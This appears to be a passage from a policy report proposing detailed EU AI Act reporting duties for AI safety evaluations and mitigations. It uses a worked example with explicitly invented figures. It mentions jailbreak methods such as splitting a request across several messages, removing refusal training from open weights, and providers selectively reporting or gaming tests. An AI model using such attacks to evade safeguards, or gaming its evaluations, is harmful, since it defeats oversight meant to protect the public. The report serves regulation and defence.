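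A requirement for a "detailed" description would be easier to check if it stated what the detail is for. If a description must be "detailed enough for a qualified evaluator to repeat the test", a regulator can ask an evaluator to try. The EU Code already requires evaluations to be reproducible. The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists several ways to show this, including securely giving the AI Office the test data and code. McCaslin and colleagues caution that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat every result, because some tests use private versions of a model. To repeat those tests, the evaluator would also need access to the private versions.

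Deadlines are the easiest quantities to check, because the AI Office only has to compare dates. Under the Code, a provider has two days to report that its model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

The Code also defines some attackers precisely. For example, providers must protect their models from theft by a group of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Code has no such definition for people who try to jailbreak a model, so the AI Office cannot tell from the text how many hours of adversarial testing are enough. A similar definition would fix this, though it would need frequent revision as attacks and mitigations improve. According to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters dropped the Code's performance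 indicators and made the reporting commitments more precise instead.

A company can also meet a precise limit dishonestly. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A number is therefore most useful if the regulator can repeat the measurement.

Graded criteria distinguish a partial answer from a full one, unlike a yes-or-no rule. They take more work to apply, and Reed and colleagues used two graders for most tests. A regulator would find it hard to justify a fine for a report that scored 0.5 instead of 1, so it may be better to publish the scores than to base fines on them.

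A duty that refers to best practice stays current without amendment, but it can be circular. The Code's glossary defines best practice as the methods "accepted amongst providers" that best assess and mitigate risk at a given time, and the state of the art as going beyond that. If providers keep their methods secret, outsiders cannot know which ones are accepted. The AI Office is in a better position to know, because signatories must justify their choice of method if it asks.

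These strengths and weaknesses favour combining required fields in the law with quantities in an annex that the regulator can revise. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with continuous guidance from the AI Office between reviews.

### Technical standards in preparation

"State of the art" would be easier to apply if a standards body had defined it. In the EU, the Commission can ask bodies such as CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards. Once the Commission lists a standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

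The current standards will not supply the missing detail on mitigations. According to the European Commission's FAQ, they concern high-risk AI systems and cover ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and record-keeping. None specifically covers dangerous-capability tests or mitigations for general-purpose models.

They are also late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures to make key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, including having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC adopted a quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system*. Such a standard governs a company's procedures, so it could help ensure that accurate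 test records exist, but it is unlikely to determine which results belong in them.

The way these bodies work has also drawn criticism. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), published on 27 November. Industry experts help write the standards, so outsiders have reason to ask who argued for leaving a requirement out.

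International standards have a similar gap. ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company set up a management system for AI, but the Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions inconsistent with the quality management that the EU AI Act requires. The Code lets signatories rely on international standards where these cover the same subjects, so providers could use a future standard on testing mitigations without waiting for a new Code.

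The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued voluntary draft guidance on managing misuse risk in 2024 and revised it in January 2025. The minimum standards due in January 2027 under the White House accord concern companies' internal controls, so they may not specify how to measure a mitigation's effect.

### Evidence from a mandatory template

The EU already has one mandatory public template, for the summary of training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the six-page template into 242 checks, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, with more weight for important facts. It combines the scores into a transparency grade, based on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, based on whether readers can find and understand it.

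In January 2026, the researchers looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none, but they found four from other providers. They also graded a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary.

| Document | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
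| Bielik (Speakleash) | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

The four good results show that a provider can fill in such a form properly without a large legal department. The Phi-4 document shows how a form exposes an evasive answer. In reply to a question about whether Microsoft had used public data for training, the document stated that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". That sentence is obviously not an answer when it appears next to a specific question, but readers might pass over it in a long essay.

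Free-text fields caused most of the difficulty. Providers filled them in differently, which made the summaries laborious to compare. Bielik's summary lost marks for referring readers to other documents. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend more structured questions, a guide to what each field should contain, and writing "not applicable" where a field does not apply. They also suggest a central website for all the summaries, because the existing ones were hard to find.

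A provider can get a high grade while telling readers little. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires little information, and the researchers excluded fields that did not apply. A template for mitigations would have the same problem if a provider could write "not applicable" because it had never tested its model without the mitigations. The duty therefore has to require providers to run this test as well as fill in the field.

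The absence of the largest providers is weaker evidence about the template, because the AI Office could not yet impose fines. Still, several large providers had released updated models by then without a summary, so a clear template did not ensure that providers complied before enforcement began. The study's five documents are also too few to show how providers behave under the threat of a fine.

### A sample duty for one evaluation and one mitigation

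The duty below is an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it. It covers a test of 200 harmful tasks and assumes that refusal training is the model's only mitigation.

| Element | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider identifies the released version and a version without refusal training, and lists any other differences between them. | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Test conditions | It states the number and type of tasks, the attempts, tools and time allowed, how it counted refusals, and when it made these choices. | McCaslin and colleagues; Martino Lena on disclosing choices |
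| Results | For each version, it gives the numbers of tasks completed and refused, and a 95% confidence interval for the share completed. | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Mitigation effect | It runs the same tasks on both versions under the same conditions and reports the results side by side. | Bowen and colleagues; second draft of the EU Code |
| Adversarial effort | At least five skilled testers spend at least 40 hours each trying to get past the mitigation. The provider reports their skills, access, hours and results. | EU Code, Appendix 3.3; Clymer and colleagues on measuring hours; invented minimums |
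| Cost to users | It reports how often each version refuses harmless requests from the same field. | Mahato |
| Known failures | It describes each kind of attack that worked, and any users for whom the mitigation was off. | EU Code, Measure 7.3; Anthropic's disclosure about its contractors' chats |
| Recipients | The AI Office receives the full record, and the public receives a redacted version. | Delaney and colleagues |
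| Deadline | The provider delivers both versions by the day of release. | EU Code, Measure 7.7; California's SB 53 |
| Update | It updates the record before releasing a change to the mitigation, within 14 days of evidence that undermines the results, and at least every six months. | EU Code, Measure 7.6; Delaney and colleagues for the 14 days |
| Redaction | It may withhold details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but none of the required figures. It marks and explains each removal, and an independent body attests that the removals do not change the conclusions. | SB 53; McCaslin and colleagues on attestation; METR's statements on redactions |

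The next table illustrates the duty with figures from the earlier invented example. It adds numbers of refusals on harmful tasks, details of the attacks and dates, all of which are also invented.

| Field | Published | Also sent to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model M 1.2 and a helpful-only version; no other known differences | Access to both versions |
| Test conditions | 200 tasks, one attempt each, same tools and time limit; refusals count as failures; all choices made before testing | The tasks, scoring code and transcripts |
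| Result without the mitigation | 120 completed, 2 refused: 60% (53–67%) | Result for each task |
| Result with it, plain requests | 4 completed, 188 refused: 2% (1–5%) | Result for each task |
| Result with it, under attack | 50 completed, 100 refused: 25% (19–31%) | Result for each task and tester |
| Mitigation effect | 97% (91–99%) on plain requests; 58% (46–68%) under attack | The calculation |
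| Adversarial effort | Five professional testers, 40 hours each, without access to the weights | The testers' qualifications and work logs |
| Cost to users | 35 of 500 harmless requests refused (7%), compared with 5 (1%) without the mitigation | The refused requests |
| Known failures | Most successful attacks split one request across several messages | Three methods, which completed 31, 12 and 7 tasks, with working prompts |
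| Redactions | Tasks and prompts withheld because they would help attackers; an independent body attests that this does not change the conclusions | None |
| Dates | Released 1 March; next update due by 1 September | The same |

The interval for the effect under attack is slightly wider than the 48% to 68% calculated earlier because it also allows for uncertainty in the 60%.

The public receives every result, but only the AI Office receives material that an attacker could use. A hospital could learn from the published column that skilled attackers get past the mitigation on a quarter of the tasks, and that an attacker who removed it would succeed on about 60%.

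A provider could still cheat or choose weak testers, so the AI Office would need to spot-check the figures, which would cost little. For example, it could give the released version 20 new tasks of the same kind, in plain wording. If the reported 2% is right, the chance that the model completes three or more is less than 1%, so three successes would justify an investigation. Employees could also report an omitted result through a whistleblower tool, which Mätzler says the AI Office has launched. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

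### Which evaluations count

The sample duty covers a test that someone has already selected. Under the Code, providers are the first to judge which evaluations are relevant enough to report.

Reporting only selected results can mislead even when each result is accurate. Suppose a provider runs the adversarial test five times, each time with a different set of 200 tasks, and the true success rate is always 25%. The lowest of the five results would be about 21% on average, so publishing only that one would make the mitigation look better than it is. McCaslin and colleagues cite research that found companies had sometimes tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and warn that similar practices could arise in safety testing.

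One solution is a register, as in medicine. A provider would list every formal evaluation it began on a given risk and give either the result or the reason there is none. Including every automated check that runs during training would be excessive, and the Code already treats these lighter tests separately. The register could cover only tests that informed the release decision and tests by outside evaluators, and the provider could keep a log of the rest for the AI Office.

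The register should also cover each group of users whose version has different mitigations. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that biological evaluations have focused on standard public release. Programmes that give approved users special access have received less consistent attention, although they may materially change a model's risks. The paper also finds that providers' results are hard to compare because methods, human baselines and formats differ. Required fields would standardise the format, but comparable methods would require at least some common tests.

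### Several mitigations at once

Testing every combination of mitigations soon becomes impractical as their number grows. Three mitigations can be switched on or off in 8 combinations, and seven in 128. A duty could instead require a test with no mitigations, a test with all of them, and a separate test for each mitigation with only that one removed. Seven mitigations would then require nine tests.

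Even nine tests would be expensive if experts had to attack all eight versions that have mitigations. At the earlier cost of $30,000 for 200 hours, testing those eight would cost $240,000. A reasonable compromise is to have experts attack the complete system and use automated attacks on the other versions. Because filters can overlap, the duty should also require a test with all outside filters off, like the one in which SecureBio found the weak refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

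### Open weights and modified models

A provider that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the copies that users have downloaded, even if those users remove the refusal training. The Code lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk. For open-weight models, the most useful figures are the test result without mitigations and how much effort it takes to remove them. If a day of extra training lets the released version in the example complete 116 of the 200 tasks, the mitigation effect falls to about 3%, and the published record should give that figure as prominently as the 97%.

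Other developers also modify open models, as Speakleash did when it built Bielik on a model from Mistral. Such changes sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that a summary should indicate whether it covers a new or a modified model and link to the original model's summary. A record of mitigations could do the same, and the developer that modified the model would repeat the test.

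Voluntary statements are a poor substitute for such fields. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million documentation cards on Hugging Face and found 1,394 that explicitly discussed the EU AI Act. Of these, 1,129 mainly claimed compliance or assigned responsibility for it, often to users, and such statements rarely explained how anyone had complied. A card can contain the required information without naming the Act, and many developers on the platform have few or no duties under it, so the figures do not measure compliance. The researchers recommend that platforms provide templates and automatically check whether compliance information is present. These checks could detect an empty field, but not whether a test result was true.

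### Small firms

A small firm can fill in the same fields as a large one, but it may be unable to afford 200 hours of expert testing. The duty could therefore require less testing from small firms but the same fields. A firm that could pay for only 20 hours would report 20, and readers could judge the result accordingly. If it used 50 tasks instead of 200, the 95% confidence interval around a 25% success rate would widen from 19–31% to about 13–37%.

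This is easier to check than the Code's general permission for small firms to give less detail. Small organisations completed the training-content summaries well, which also suggests that forms are not the main obstacle. But describing data requires no experiments, so the summaries are not evidence that small firms could afford to test their mitigations.

### Frequent changes

A provider that adjusts its filters every week would need 10,400 hours of expert testing a year to repeat the full test each time. The duty could instead require the automated part of the test after every change, and new expert testing only if the automated result worsens noticeably. In the example, the provider could call the testers back if the model completed more than 10 of the 200 plainly worded tasks, the upper end of the published interval. It would also need them for the six-monthly update, because a new kind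 of attack may not affect the automated result.

Frequent updates also make it easy to lose old results. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), a set of documentation templates for the EU AI Act, recommends keeping each version of a document as a record that nobody edits later. It has separate documents for data, models and applications, which refer to one another, so a provider can change a filter outside the model without rewriting the model's record. The Code's requirement for a dated log of changes fits this approach. If a researcher discovered in June that an attack had worked since April, the AI Office could look up which filter was running in April and what the provider had reported about it.
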